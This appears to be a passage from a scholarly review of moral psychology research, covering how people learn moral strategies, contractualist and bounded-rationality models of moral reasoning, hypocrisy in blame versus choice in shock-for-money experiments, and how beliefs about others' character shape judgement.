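| 4 | 727 | Tested only with strategy learning taken into account | 86% | 42% |

The effects on agreement with rule-based morality were smaller (0.17 and 0.20 in the second and third experiments). In the second experiment, participants also divided £200 between two medical charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and the other funds conventional studies. Participants gave the first charity £98 on average if cost–benefit reasoning had succeeded and £87 if rules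 had, a difference that was only just significant (d = 0.17). In the third experiment, the effect on donations was not significant across all participants, but it was among those who showed strong evidence of learning about strategies.

In their fourth experiment, Maier and colleagues tested whether participants had simply worked out what the researchers wanted. They measured attitudes and donations about two hours later on average, in what looked like an unrelated study from another university. Strategy learners still showed the effects, so a wish to please the researchers is an unlikely explanation. However, two hours is too short to show much about whether the learning lasts. Outcomes in the experiments also depended on the strategy every time, which is rare in life.

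The evidence that people learned to trust rules in general is weaker than the evidence that they learned to trust cost–benefit reasoning. When rules succeeded, most participants' choices were consistent with learning whether to act. In eight of the 13 dilemmas, the proposed action broke a rule, so someone who had only learned not to act would have chosen the rule option more often than not. Maier and colleagues suggest that rules are harder to learn about as a class, because success with "tell the truth" may not seem relevant to "do not kill".

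The researchers found little sign of model-free learning. Participants' estimates of how new decisions would turn out shifted towards the successful strategy, but their discomfort at imagining firing a prop gun did not differ between the groups (d = 0.06). This isn't strong evidence against Cushman's theory, because 13 written stories could hardly outweigh a lifetime of learning that guns are dangerous. They also acknowledge that someone who had come to dislike an option might infer from the dislike that the option would turn out badly.

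Before choosing, participants also rated how morally right each proposed act was. The outcomes affected these ratings less consistently than choices, although an analysis of all the experiments together found an overall effect. Maier and colleagues suggest that some people took the question to be about the act itself, whatever its results. If so, people can learn a strategy for choosing and use it less when they judge. Participants rated only their own possible acts, though, and judgements of other people might change more or less.

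### What everyone would agree to

People sometimes settle a conflict by asking what everyone involved would accept. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, argue that much of moral thinking approximates this process. Ideally, the people affected by a decision would negotiate an arrangement that benefited them all. They usually lack the time, information or goodwill, so they use less demanding methods that tend to give similar results.

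Levine and colleagues take their main example of mutual benefit from bargaining theory. In the Nash bargaining solution, rational bargainers choose the arrangement with the highest *product* of their gains. Suppose two people have to share ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving them all to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person gains nothing, so the product is zero. With five tokens each, they gain $5 and $10. The total falls to $15, but the product is 50, the highest possible. Levine and colleagues think this split is closer to most people's idea of fairness.

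Gains are measured against what each person would have if the talks failed, so someone with little to fall back on gets a worse deal. This is a realistic description of wage negotiations but a less convincing one of morality. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people think those with no bargaining power still have basic rights.

According to the theory, people can save effort by agreeing on a standard to reuse instead of negotiating each case, or by imagining the negotiation instead of holding it. "Leave your number" is a reusable standard that most drivers would accept, since any of them might return to a dented car. A driver who is rushing a child to hospital can imagine asking the owner, who would probably tell her to go and phone later. On this account, rules and calculations of welfare are both shortcuts to agreement, and people can revise a rule when it no longer serves that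 purpose.

In the footbridge case, the theory can't predict people's answer until it specifies which agreement they imagine. The man on the bridge would refuse a bargain about this one case, because he gains nothing from being pushed. If the six people had chosen a policy before knowing who would stand where, pushing would have given each of them five chances in six of surviving, compared with one in six otherwise. But they might still reject a general policy that allowed strangers to push them off bridges.

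If people use shortcuts to save effort, they should use them less when more is at stake. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource rational moral judgment*, varied the stakes in two dilemmas and found that as the stakes rose, people relied less on a general rule and more on a method that takes more effort. This supports a trade-off between effort and accuracy, but people would make the same trade-off if they were approximating the greatest total benefit. Evidence for contractualism in particular has to come from cases like the ten tokens, where agreement and total benefit give different answers.

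### Objections from the 2026 commentaries

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published responses from other researchers in June 2026. One of them, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the methods may form less of a hierarchy than Levine and colleagues propose. It cites inconsistent decisions, preferences in judgement and the lasting influence of model-free decisions as signs that people's capacity to compute does not by itself determine which method they use.

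The experiments with fake guns support this point, because the aversion remains even though it takes almost no effort to work out that a prop can't hurt anyone. Maier and colleagues' results also fit, because participants changed strategy without any change in their time or ability. A defender could reply that people learn from experience which shortcuts are worth using, and that this is a sensible use of limited effort. That reply accounts for the changes in strategy, but it explains the aversion to fake guns less well.

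In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier question the ideal at the top of the hierarchy, arguing that other moral theories could be combined with limited resources in the same way. One candidate is global consequentialism, which recommends whichever way of deciding has the best results, even if that means following rules. This theory fits their experiments, in which people moved towards whichever strategy had worked.

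Some moral judgements seem to concern beings who could not take part in any agreement. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that Levine and colleagues understate how many such judgements their theory struggles to explain and overstate what its rivals cannot explain. People could imagine bargaining on an animal's behalf, but an animal has nothing to offer and no way to refuse, so its imagined share would have to come from some source of concern other than bargaining.

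In *The third axis*, Kuhlmeier and Dunfield think the theory leaves out an earlier step, because an agreement is useful only if the other party will keep it. People must first identify reliable partners, which requires moral inference. The driver's promise to phone tomorrow is useful only if the owner has reason to believe her.

In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues reply to the commentaries and use them to revise the theory and clarify its limits. The theory would be easier to test if it specified exactly how people represent an agreement and how much effort each method takes. As a step towards this, *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works towards a probabilistic model of imagined negotiation.

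### How many people, and how far ahead

Two people who both simulate consequences can still disagree because they simulate different ones. One neighbour may think only about the car's owner, but follow the effects through to a lost day's work and a higher insurance premium. Another may consider everyone who parks on the street, but only the immediate effect on each. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes moral reasoning by how widely it looks across those affected (breadth) and how far it follows the effects (depth).

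They represent a situation as a network of people or groups, with links between those who affect one another:

- Breadth is the number of people or groups that someone distinguishes plus the number of links between them.
- Depth is the number of steps into the future for which someone traces the consequences.
- Regret is the true value of the best available action minus the true value of the action chosen.

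Greater breadth means each step takes more effort to trace. In the simplest version of their formula, with every constant set to 1, the total effort is breadth + breadth × depth. Someone limited to 60 units of effort can look 11 steps ahead with a breadth of 5, but only 5 steps with a breadth of 10 and 2 steps with a breadth of 20.

Their worked example concerns a moderator on a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. These five users and the six links between them give a breadth of 11. The moderator can punish only the extremists or punish the connector as well. Punishing the connector quickly reduces the spread of extreme views but causes resentment, which slowly reaches everyone. The best choice therefore seems to change as the moderator looks further ahead (values closer to zero are better):

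| Steps traced | Punish extremists only | Punish connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead punishes the connector and has a regret of about 0.32. One who looks ten steps ahead makes the better choice. But if the moderator groups the connector with the extremists, all three must receive the same treatment, so the better option is unavailable however far ahead the moderator looks.

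Kanwal and colleagues place ethical theories in the same space. Utilitarians consider many people to a moderate depth, while contractualists consider the objections of a few people in great depth. Rule-followers save effort by excluding some actions from the start. Virtuous people act on learned dispositions, with a depth of zero. On this account, people with the same values can disagree because they divide their limited effort differently.

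This proposal is theoretical and has no experimental support. Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers in the example to illustrate the trade-off, and they call their descriptions of the ethical theories caricatures. Calculating regret also requires knowing what is truly best, and people often disagree about that. Depth partly repeats the earlier distinction between habitual valuation, which involves no looking ahead, and model-based valuation, which involves looking at least one step ahead. Breadth adds a new distinction, because two people who look equally far ahead may still differ in whom they consider.

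It will be difficult to measure depth and breadth separately. Kanwal and colleagues treat slower responses as one sign of greater depth. But Volz and colleagues found that people decided more slowly whenever another person was involved, so a slow response could also reflect breadth.

### Strategies and the three-part division

A list of strategies can be compatible with the division into choice, judgement and inference. Moral choice, judgement and inference could be three kinds of problem, and habits, simulations, rules and imagined agreements could be ways of solving them. Similarly, people can multiply from memory or on paper, whether they are splitting a bill or filing a tax return. Inverse planning, for example, uses simulated choices to infer character.

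The two divisions conflict when they predict different patterns of similarity. If strategy matters most, a driver and a neighbour who both follow rules should respond to the same features of a situation, and both should differ from people who calculate. Yu and colleagues instead look for a stable harm aversion (κ) that connects one person's choices, judgements and inferences. A woman who calculates when she chooses and follows a rule when she judges would seem to have two values of κ, even if her concern for other people never changed.

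This offers an explanation of hypocrisy, but almost any mismatch could be attributed to a change of strategy. To test the explanation, researchers would need to identify the strategy independently of the answers it is meant to explain.

The type of problem also limits which strategies are useful. Simulation can help a person making a choice predict the outcome, but a person assigning blame often knows the outcome already and may instead use simulation to work out what the agent expected.

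Maier and colleagues' method could show how far people carry a strategy from one activity to another. Researchers could let participants learn from their own choices that cost–benefit reasoning works, then ask them to judge strangers who had faced similar dilemmas. If participants became more lenient towards strangers who broke rules for the greater good, choice and judgement would seem to draw on the same learned strategy. If only their choices changed, people would seem to select a strategy separately for each activity.

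## Do people judge others by the standards they act on?

The neighbour who condemns the driver may later scrape a car himself. If he uses the same calculation to choose and to judge, his opinion of her should help predict whether he leaves a note. If he uses separate processes, he could sincerely blame her and still drive away from his own accident.

Choice and judgement can agree to different degrees. At a minimum, people should blame others more for accepting offers that they would refuse themselves. People with higher harm aversion (κ) should also judge harm more strictly. The strictest form of agreement requires each person to trade money against pain at the same rate in both, so that someone who would deliver a shock for no less than £4 blames others who accept less. Agreement about which acts are worse is weak evidence that choice and judgement share a calculation, because a person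 can rank harms correctly and still commit the worst of them for a small sum.

### Other people's blame in the chooser's brain

Much of the case that choice and judgement share a calculation rests on a brain-imaging study that Molly Crockett and four colleagues published in 2017. Twenty-eight people chose between money and shocks in the scanner, and a different group rated how blameworthy such choices were. Raters with a higher κ for others were also stricter about harm, so choice and judgement agreed at least in direction.

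Yu and colleagues connect these results with an idea found in Adam Smith and Freud, that conscience is judging oneself the way one normally judges others. If so, a person deciding whether to shock a stranger is also working out how much blame the act deserves.

The scans gave this idea some support. While people were choosing, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex (LPFC) tracked the profit they could make by shocking the Receiver, but not the profit from shocking themselves. It also tracked how blameworthy the other group had rated the harmful choices. The LPFC's link to the part of the striatum that responded to profit varied with people's moral decisions. Crockett's team suggested that the LPFC reduces the striatum's response to ill-gotten money. In Neuroscience News' *Ill Gotten Gains Are Worth Less in the Brain*, the senior author says the values behind people's decisions respond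 flexibly to moral consequences.

So the brain of someone making a choice seems to carry information about how observers would judge that choice. This could happen in at least two ways. The chooser might be doing the same calculation as a judge, or might be predicting the result of a separate process of judgement and treating the expected blame as one more reason against the option. In the second case, judgement would be an input to choice, and the two would not share a calculation.

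The LPFC result also does not show a specific link to blame. Blame in this task depends heavily on profit and pain, so activity in any region that tracks the profit from harming others will correlate with blame to some extent. The blame ratings came from different people than the choices did, so the researchers could not compare one person's brain activity while choosing and while judging.

In the same scans, hyperaltruism was correlated with a weaker response to ill-gotten money in the striatum, but not with responses to pain. However, 28 people is a small sample for correlations of this kind. In the anterior cingulate cortex, the correlation between hyperaltruism and the difference in response to one's own and others' pain was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.47, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

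### Tainted money

In *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money*, Siegel, van der Plas and colleagues (2022) re-examined the choices of the same 28 people and ran two new experiments. They call money "dirty" if it comes from shocks to someone else and "clean" if it comes from shocks to oneself.

They first asked *when* in a decision people turn against dirty money. Each trial began with a screen showing who would receive the shocks, and the amounts appeared afterwards. Someone with a simple rule against profiting from others' pain could therefore lean towards refusing before seeing any numbers. In a drift-diffusion model, this would move the starting point closer to the threshold for refusal. Someone who weighs each offer would start from the same place for both kinds of money but accumulate evidence differently once the numbers appeared:

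Drift rate = β_m Δm + β_s Δs

Here β_m and β_s are the weights on the extra money and the extra shocks. The model with separate weights for dirty and clean money predicted choices and response times much better than the model with separate starting points. Adding separate starting points to the better model didn't improve it. So on average, people seem to have weighed the offers instead of applying a rule in advance, although a few individuals could have used one.

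The weights also help distinguish a dislike of the money from a dislike of the harm, which κ alone cannot do. The table shows each weight for dirty money divided by the same weight for clean money, so a value of 1 means the money's source made no difference to that weight.

| Choices | Weight on money | Weight on shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Original 28 people, money for themselves | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| 61 new people, money for themselves | 0.74 | 1.06 (not significant) |
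| The same 61 people, money for charity | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.92 (borderline) |

The new participants valued £10 earned by shocking a stranger about as much as £7.35 earned by shocking themselves. Both samples discounted money earned by shocking a stranger, but the extra weight they gave to others' pain was small and appeared clearly only in the first sample. The discount disappeared when the money went to a children's cancer charity.

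Siegel and colleagues also asked 130 people to rate a Decider who shocked a stranger for money, from 0 (extremely praiseworthy) to 100 (extremely blameworthy). The average rating was 63 when the Decider kept the money and 50, the midpoint between praise and blame, when it went to the charity. Judges therefore largely excused the harm if it served a good cause.

The 61 people chose to shock the stranger about equally often for the charity and for their own profit, though one might expect them to do it more readily for the charity if they applied the same standard to their own choices as to other people's. The gap between dirty and clean money closed mainly because they were much less willing to take shocks *themselves* for the charity than for their own profit. Siegel and colleagues summarise their findings as showing that people accept dirty money more willingly for a good cause, but they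 found a change in the difference between dirty and clean money, not in how often people accepted dirty money. A shared calculation could still explain the result if the reduced blame made up for the reduced appeal of money that one doesn't keep, but the experiment cannot show whether it did.

They then looked for a direct link between the judges' blame and the choosers' preferences. For each combination of money and shocks, they calculated how much more blame judges assigned for harm done for profit than for charity, and how much more attractive choosers found the harmful option when it brought profit than when it helped the charity. The two differences correlated at 0.52. The researchers suggest that people may imagine how observers would judge them and adjust their choices to match.

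The correlation only weakly supports this. It is positive, so the additional blame tended to be greater for the combinations where profit was more tempting. People who adjusted their choices to avoid blame should show the opposite. The correlation is also poor evidence of how closely choice and judgement are related, because both differences are weighted sums of the same amounts of money and shocks. Two unrelated sets of weights would produce a correlation of 0.52 or more about a third of the time.

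A more useful comparison is how much money it takes to offset one shock, for judges and for Deciders. Judges' blame ratings rose by about 1.7 points for each extra shock and fell by about 1.9 points for each extra pound, so roughly 90p offset one shock. The Deciders in the 2014 experiment paid 40p to spare the Receiver a shock and needed 50p to add one. Judges thus appear to require more money to offset a stranger's pain than Deciders do. But the two groups were different people in different experiments, and the judges had no money at stake. A convincing comparison would need both rates from the same person.

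### An index of hypocrisy

Contreras-Huerta and colleagues did have both kinds of data from the same 61 people. They used the choice equation to estimate each participant's probability of choosing harm on each of the 72 trials that the participant judged a week or more later. They then combined it with the blame the participant had assigned:

Hypocritical blame = Σ [blame × P(choose harm)]

Contreras-Huerta and colleagues measured hypocrisy with an index on which participants score highly if they assign a lot of blame to choices they were likely to make themselves. Scores varied widely between people, and 97% were above zero. The researchers conclude that nearly everyone showed at least some hypocrisy.

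That conclusion doesn't follow, because the index multiplies two numbers that cannot be negative. The softmax rule never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the only way to score zero is to assign no blame at all to any of the 72 choices. A perfectly consistent person would still get a positive score. Suppose four people respond to a generous offer (£15 for one shock) and a mean one (£1 for 15 shocks):

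| Person | Chance of accepting (generous, mean) | Blame for accepting (generous, mean) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 90%, 10% | 10, 90 | 18 |
| Easy-going | 90%, 90% | 20, 20 | 36 |
| Strict | 5%, 5% | 90, 90 | 9 |
| Hypocritical | 90%, 90% | 90, 90 | 162 |

The index identifies the hypocrite, but it also gives a score of 18 to the discriminating person, who blames others only for what she would refuse. The easy-going person scores twice that, although he hardly blames anyone for doing what he does. The 97% figure therefore shows only that nearly everyone blamed somebody for something.

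Differences between people on the index are more informative, but they reflect selfishness as well as hypocrisy. People who harm more often will generally score higher however they judge others, and the index is strongly correlated with κ for others. The gap between a person's price per shock when choosing and when blaming is a better measure of hypocrisy. It is zero for a consistent person and negative for someone who holds others to a lower standard than their own.

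### Guilt without reform

People usually assume that hypocrites who blame others for what they do themselves want to look principled but don't really accept the principle. *Neural and Cognitive Signatures of Guilt Predict Hypocritical Blame* (2022), which introduced the index, tested this assumption. While in a scanner, 62 adults in the UK made choices that weighed profit against a stranger's pain, and they later judged other people for identical decisions. The 2025 analysis used 61 of these 62 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence about how choice and judgement are related.

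In the same study, 188 observers in the United States thought that people who condemned a harmful choice they had made themselves were hypocritical, immoral and untrustworthy. But participants with higher scores on the index reported feeling more conflicted about their decisions. They also showed stronger brain responses related to guilt and moral standards. This suggests that many hypocritical blamers do hold the standards they apply to others. They also had little reason to pretend, since they had made their choices in private.

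The correlation with guilt could have a simpler cause, though. People who never shock a stranger for money have little to feel guilty about, and those who refuse every offer without hesitation have little reason to feel torn. People who sometimes accept will tend to feel guiltier and more torn, and to score higher on the index, even if they judge others by the standard they follow themselves. To show that guilt goes with hypocrisy in particular, researchers need to compare people who harm equally often but differ in how much they blame others.

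If hypocritical blamers mean what they say, they may find it too hard to act on. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues tested this with their handle-squeezing task. In each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze at 30% to 70% of their maximum strength for two to ten credits. On half of the trials, the credits went to a stranger, who was not the person they had been able to shock.

Participants with higher scores on the index were less willing to work for the stranger, but about as willing as anyone else to work for themselves. Most of the difference appeared when the task was easy and the reward was large, when most people are happy to help. Even after choosing to work for the stranger, they squeezed less hard. They also failed more often on these trials, but failures were so rare (about 3% of attempts for the stranger) that a few participants could account for this.

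Contreras-Huerta and colleagues argue that general selfishness doesn't explain the result, because they included κ for others in the analysis. That adjustment allows for people with a low κ working less overall, but not for their working less for strangers *than for themselves*. This difference is the main finding about hypocrisy, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers had linked it to harm aversion. The weak correlation between κ and willingness to work for others supports their argument but doesn't make up for this omission.

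### Honest judges and profitable lies

The shock task may make choice and judgement look more alike than they are, since both involve the same two numbers. A recent experiment on lying found a sharper difference between them. *The neuroscience of hypocrisy points to a communication breakdown in the brain* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, in which Valley Liu and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China had 58 people play a card game in a scanner. Each player helped a learner identify a hidden number and could report it honestly or lie, but lying paid more. The same people then watched someone else play and rated each decision from extremely immoral to extremely moral.

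Profit strongly influenced people's own choices, but they judged the other player by whether that player had been honest. In the shock task, by contrast, judges partly excused harm that brought a large profit. One reason may be that a report is either honest or a lie, so judges can apply a rule without considering the money. There is no such obvious line between five shocks and ten, so judges may use the profit to help decide how bad the choice was.

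The result fits the proposal that people can calculate when they choose and follow a rule when they judge. It is hard to explain if people use the same calculation for both and give each consideration the same weight. However, the players earned money from their own lies and nothing from the other player's, so the two tasks differed in financial incentive as well as point of view.

The researchers then found that patterns of activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) were similar across the two tasks in people whose choices matched their judgements, but not in inconsistent people. While these people were choosing, their vmPFC also had weaker connections with regions that process rewards and moral rules. Xiaochu Zhang, one of the researchers, concludes that inconsistent people know their own principles but fail to apply them.

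The match between vmPFC activity patterns in the two tasks could simply reflect people's behaviour. If the vmPFC represents how good or bad a lie seems overall, its activity should be more similar across the tasks in people who value lies more similarly in both. The match would then show that the vmPFC is involved in both tasks, but it wouldn't explain why some people are consistent.

Liu and colleagues recruited another 52 people to test whether the vmPFC affects consistency. Half received transcranial temporal interference stimulation, which sends high-frequency currents through electrodes on the scalp to produce a slower rhythm where the currents cross deep in the brain. The other half received a sham version. Those who received real stimulation showed a wider gap between what they did and what they condemned than those who received the sham.

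This is stronger evidence than the scans, but Dolan goes too far in treating it as proof that the vmPFC directly controls moral consistency. With about 26 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise, and the currents may have affected neighbouring or connected regions. The gap could also have widened only because stimulated people lied more, which would suggest that the vmPFC helps people act on their principles, or only because they judged more harshly, which would suggest that it moderates blame.

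Studies of brain damage point towards the first of these. According to the meta-analysis *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, patients with vmPFC lesions can behave irresponsibly and inappropriately even though their knowledge of moral norms and their general thinking are intact. So people need more than knowledge of a norm to act on it. But being able to state a norm differs from blaming someone for breaking it, and these patients may also judge particular acts in unusual ways.

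### Real choices and imagined ones

In most of these comparisons, the stakes also differ. Participants choose with real money and real consequences, but they lose nothing by blaming someone. A gap between their choices and their judgments could come from the difference between acting and judging, or just from the difference between real and imaginary stakes.

Imagined situations may leave out some of the feelings that guide real conduct. *‘Imagined guilt’ vs ‘recollected guilt’* compared people's brain activity while they remembered things they had felt guilty about with their activity while they thought about invented situations designed to make them feel guilty. The memories produced more activity in several regions involved in emotion and in thinking about other people. The invented situations produced no significant increase over neutral ones. The study may have missed an increase, and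 memories are richer than invented stories in many ways besides guilt. Still, if guilt helps stop people from harming others, researchers who ask "what would you do?" may be measuring choices made without one of the main restraints on real conduct.

Some patterns persist when the stakes are imaginary. In the online experiment with imaginary shocks, people still chose the helpful option more often for a stranger than for themselves. Judgement and choice can also differ without real stakes. The students who read moral dilemmas for Tassy and colleagues gave different answers about what was acceptable and what they would do, although neither answer had consequences.

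Researchers could separate the effect of real stakes from the effect of deciding for oneself by asking the same people to choose among real offers, say what they would choose if the same offers were imaginary but treated as real, and rate someone else's choice. If the imagined choices resembled the ratings, real stakes would explain most of the gap between real choices and ratings. If they resembled the real choices, deciding for oneself would matter more than having something to lose.

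### Telling the explanations apart

There are three main explanations of why people condemn what they do themselves. They may have a *double standard*, with a laxer rule for themselves. They may have *weak will*, accepting a single standard but giving in to temptation. Or they may use the same calculation with *different inputs*. When a person is offered £10, she thinks about what she could do with it. When she judges someone else's choice, the money isn't hers to spend, so she can reach a different answer without changing her standards or giving in to temptation.

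The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Guilt and conflict suggest weak will, since people who truly held themselves to a laxer rule would have less reason to feel bad. But someone who weighs a large profit against another person's pain can also feel torn while following a single standard. The effort results are also ambiguous. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues interpret them as a sign that hypocritical blamers are too sensitive to the effort of acting well. But these participants also responded less to rewards for the stranger, as one would expect if they cared less about other people's gains.

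Two changes to the shock task could separate the explanations. In one, participants choose whether to shock the Receiver, but the money goes to another stranger. This removes the personal temptation, and the profit goes to someone else both when participants choose and when they judge. In the other, participants keep the money but commit a week in advance to the lowest price they will accept per shock. People with weak will should set a higher minimum when they commit in advance. For each change, researchers would compare each participant's price per shock when choosing with the price implied by their blame ratings.

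| Explanation | Money goes to another stranger | Binding price set a week ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Double standard | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Weak will | Gap closes | Gap narrows |
| Different inputs | Gap closes | Gap remains |

The charity condition used by Siegel and colleagues comes close to the first of these changes, but a cancer charity, unlike an ordinary stranger, gives people a moral reason to accept the money. The same participants would also have to judge others, some of them before making their own choices. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues always had participants choose first, because seeing others' decisions can change people's own. Each order introduces its own bias, and researchers can measure both biases only by randomly assigning participants to an order.

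## How beliefs about another person's character affect judgement and choice

Seeing what other people do can change what we do, so Contreras-Huerta and colleagues had participants choose before they judged. It can also change how we judge those people later. After watching the driver leave without a note, her neighbour may blame her more when she blocks his drive. He may also feel less obliged to leave a note if he scrapes a car himself.

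In both cases, his belief about the driver's character affects his response to something else. He might consider this belief as one more fact when he judges or chooses. Or learning about her might change the harm aversion (κ) that he uses for both judgement and choice.

### Learning about a good and a bad agent

*Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018) reports six experiments in which people predicted agents' choices in the shock task. In most of them, participants learned about a "bad" agent, who would shock a stranger for about 43p (κ = 0.3), and a "good" agent, who wanted about £2.40 (κ = 0.7). The researchers chose the offers so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn equally well about both, so any difference in learning had to come from the participants.

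The participants learned accurately. In the first experiment, with 38 people in a laboratory, the model estimated their final beliefs about κ at 0.33 for the bad agent and 0.68 for the good one. In the second, 163 people online could also entrust money to each agent, and they gave the good one about twice as much. Beliefs about character thus affected a choice, though participants may have been guarding against a selfish agent keeping the money rather than expressing moral approval.

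Yu and colleagues say the model explained 87% of the variance in the laboratory, but the 2018 paper gives the same figure as *accuracy*. If this means that the model reproduced 87% of participants' predictions, the fit is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would reproduce about half.

The main finding is that people were less sure about the bad agent. The table shows their average ratings of their own uncertainty, with higher numbers meaning less certain:

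| Experiment | People | Belief about | Bad or low-skill agent | Good or high-skill agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | Character | 28.6 | 20.6 |
| 2 | 163 | Character | 33.1 | 24.1 |
| 4 | 109 | Character | 29.3 | 24.2 |
| 4 | 111 | Basketball skill | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 189 | Character | 27.9 | 24.2 |
| 5 | The same 189 | Basketball skill | 28.9 | 27.3 |

Beliefs about the bad agent were also more volatile, meaning they changed faster. In the first three experiments, the difference in volatility was roughly what Siegel and colleagues equate with a 20% difference in the variance of a belief. People revise a belief in proportion to its uncertainty, so an equally surprising choice would change their view of the good agent about a fifth less than their view of the bad agent.

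Neither the ratings nor the model showed a significant asymmetry when people learned about a strong and a weak basketball player. In the fifth experiment, the good and bad agents were equally skilled at basketball, but people were slightly less sure of the bad agent's skill as well as his character. Thinking that someone is bad seems to create uncertainty that then affects other beliefs about them.

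### Why people are less sure about bad agents

Siegel and colleagues suggest that a bad person is a potential threat, and that threats make people pay more attention and hold their beliefs less firmly. *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others* found that people prefer to learn about the motives of immoral people. This offers some support for the suggestion, but people can be curious about a motive without feeling threatened.

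The asymmetry might instead arise because people expect others to behave well and so find the bad agent surprising. To check this, the researchers asked 30 other people how most participants would choose. Their average answer implied a κ of 0.445, slightly closer to the bad agent but not significantly different from 0.5, the midpoint between the two agents. In the second experiment, participants who expected better behaviour did not show a larger asymmetry. These results count against the explanation, although the first comes from a small sample.

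Another possibility is that people think bad agents are less consistent. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* notes that a Bayesian learner who sees bad agents as more changeable would be more uncertain about them and update faster. Such a learner need not feel threatened. This explanation fits the results for basketball skill only if people think that someone who behaves badly will also be erratic at sport.

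The "bad" agent may also have seemed ambiguous rather than bad. On a scale from "nasty" to "nice", people in the first two experiments rated his character at about 42 and the good agent's at about 80. If 42 was close to the middle of the scale, the results may show that people are less sure about mixed characters than about clearly nice ones. Testing an agent who shocked strangers for a penny would help to show whether people are also less sure about clearly bad characters. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to serious crimes such as assault or murder.

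In their sixth experiment, each of 364 people learned about one agent, good or bad, whose κ then rose or fell by 0.2. Character ratings moved by an average of 19 points for bad agents and 15 for good ones. This gap appeared mainly when the agent improved. The researchers conclude that volatile beliefs may help people to forgive.

That is possible, but the same pattern could arise because the good agent probably started close to the top of the scale and had little room to rise. Ratings also moved about twice as far when agents got worse (22 points) as when they improved (11 points), so people who quickly raise their opinion of a bad stranger may lower their opinion of a good one even faster.

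*A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* again reports that participants were less certain about the bad agent than about the good one. This difference was much smaller in 20 people with untreated borderline personality disorder than in 106 people without it.

*Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* suggests that someone can accurately estimate how another person trades money against pain (κ) without drawing the usual moral conclusion from it. In this study of men in prison, those with more exposure to violence were no worse at learning the agents' κ, but they were worse at turning this knowledge into an overall impression of character. The paper describes this as an effect of violence, but a comparison between prisoners cannot establish that violence was the cause.

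### From character to blame

In *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame*, Siegel, Crockett and Dolan (2017) tested whether impressions of a person's character change how people judge that person's particular acts. Participants watched agents make about 30 choices each about whether to shock someone for money, and rated every choice from blameworthy to praiseworthy. The bad agents would shock someone for about 40p and the good ones for about £2.43. The first experiment had 40 participants who might receive shocks themselves, and the second had 40 who had just made such choices.

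Both profit and pain had more influence on blame when the agent was bad. Each extra shock increased blame for a harmful choice more when the agent was bad than when the agent was good, and each extra pound of profit reduced it more. In an exploratory analysis, bad agents also gained more praise than good ones for each shock they spared the victim.

The researchers also varied whether the agent acted. On each trial, one option would take effect unless the agent pressed a key to switch to the other. People judged harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inactions, and this difference was about the same for good and bad agents. So a bad reputation did not increase the influence of every factor in people's judgements.

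A good agent and a bad agent faced the same offers and made the same choice about two thirds of the time. When their choices matched, people judged the bad agent slightly more harshly. The difference was significant in the second experiment (p = 0.02) but not quite in the first (p = 0.08).

This comes close to a direct test of the person-centred view, which would show whether character affects judgement even when observers know everything about the act. The participants knew the money, the shocks and the choice, and they had no reason to think that the bad agent had failed to notice something. But they could have inferred that the agents had different attitudes to the act. Suppose two agents, with κ of 0.3 and 0.7, each accept £10 for three shocks. By the choice equation, the offer is worth 6.1 to the first and 0.9 to the second. An observer who knows their histories could reasonably see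 the first as eager and the second as reluctant, and blame the first more.

The stronger influence of profit and pain may have a simpler cause. The good agents usually harmed only when the profit was high. If the first few pounds excuse a harmful act more than later ones do, profit will seem to matter less for good agents even if observers ignore character. Siegel and colleagues raise a related problem with helpful choices: the bad agents never gave up more than £1. Researchers could avoid both problems by showing people each agent's history and then asking them to judge the same new choices for every agent.

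The agents' choices also always had the results the agents expected, so the experiments cannot show whether people paid more attention to a bad agent's intentions or to the harm itself. Siegel and colleagues suggest varying at random whether a choice takes effect. They suspect that the harm matters more, because blame may serve to teach people to behave better, and those with a bad record need more teaching. That would explain why harm counts for more when a bad person causes it, but it explains less well why a large profit excuses a bad person more.

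### From a peer's choices to one's own

In their 2021 experiments on peer influence, Yu and colleagues studied how inference affects choice. In the first, 100 people online each predicted 50 computer-generated choices by either a considerate peer (κ = 0.8) or a selfish one (κ = 0.2). Participants then said which goal, earning money or avoiding shocks, better described their peer. Of the 52 who had seen the selfish peer, 44 chose earning money, and 36 of the 48 who had seen the considerate peer chose avoiding shocks.

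In the second experiment, 68 people made real choices before and after predicting the choices of one of these peers. Average κ rose from 0.44 to 0.52 after the considerate peer and fell from 0.50 to 0.41 after the selfish one, which are changes of similar size. People who had predicted the considerate peer then wanted 38% more money per shock, and those who had predicted the selfish peer wanted 31% less.

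The researchers left out ten people whose κ was already more extreme than their peer's. This could have produced a false effect, because some people have an unusually low κ on one occasion by chance, and removing them only from the selfish peer's group makes that group's average likely to fall at the next measurement. But the results held when the researchers removed people with extreme values at both ends from both groups, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain them.

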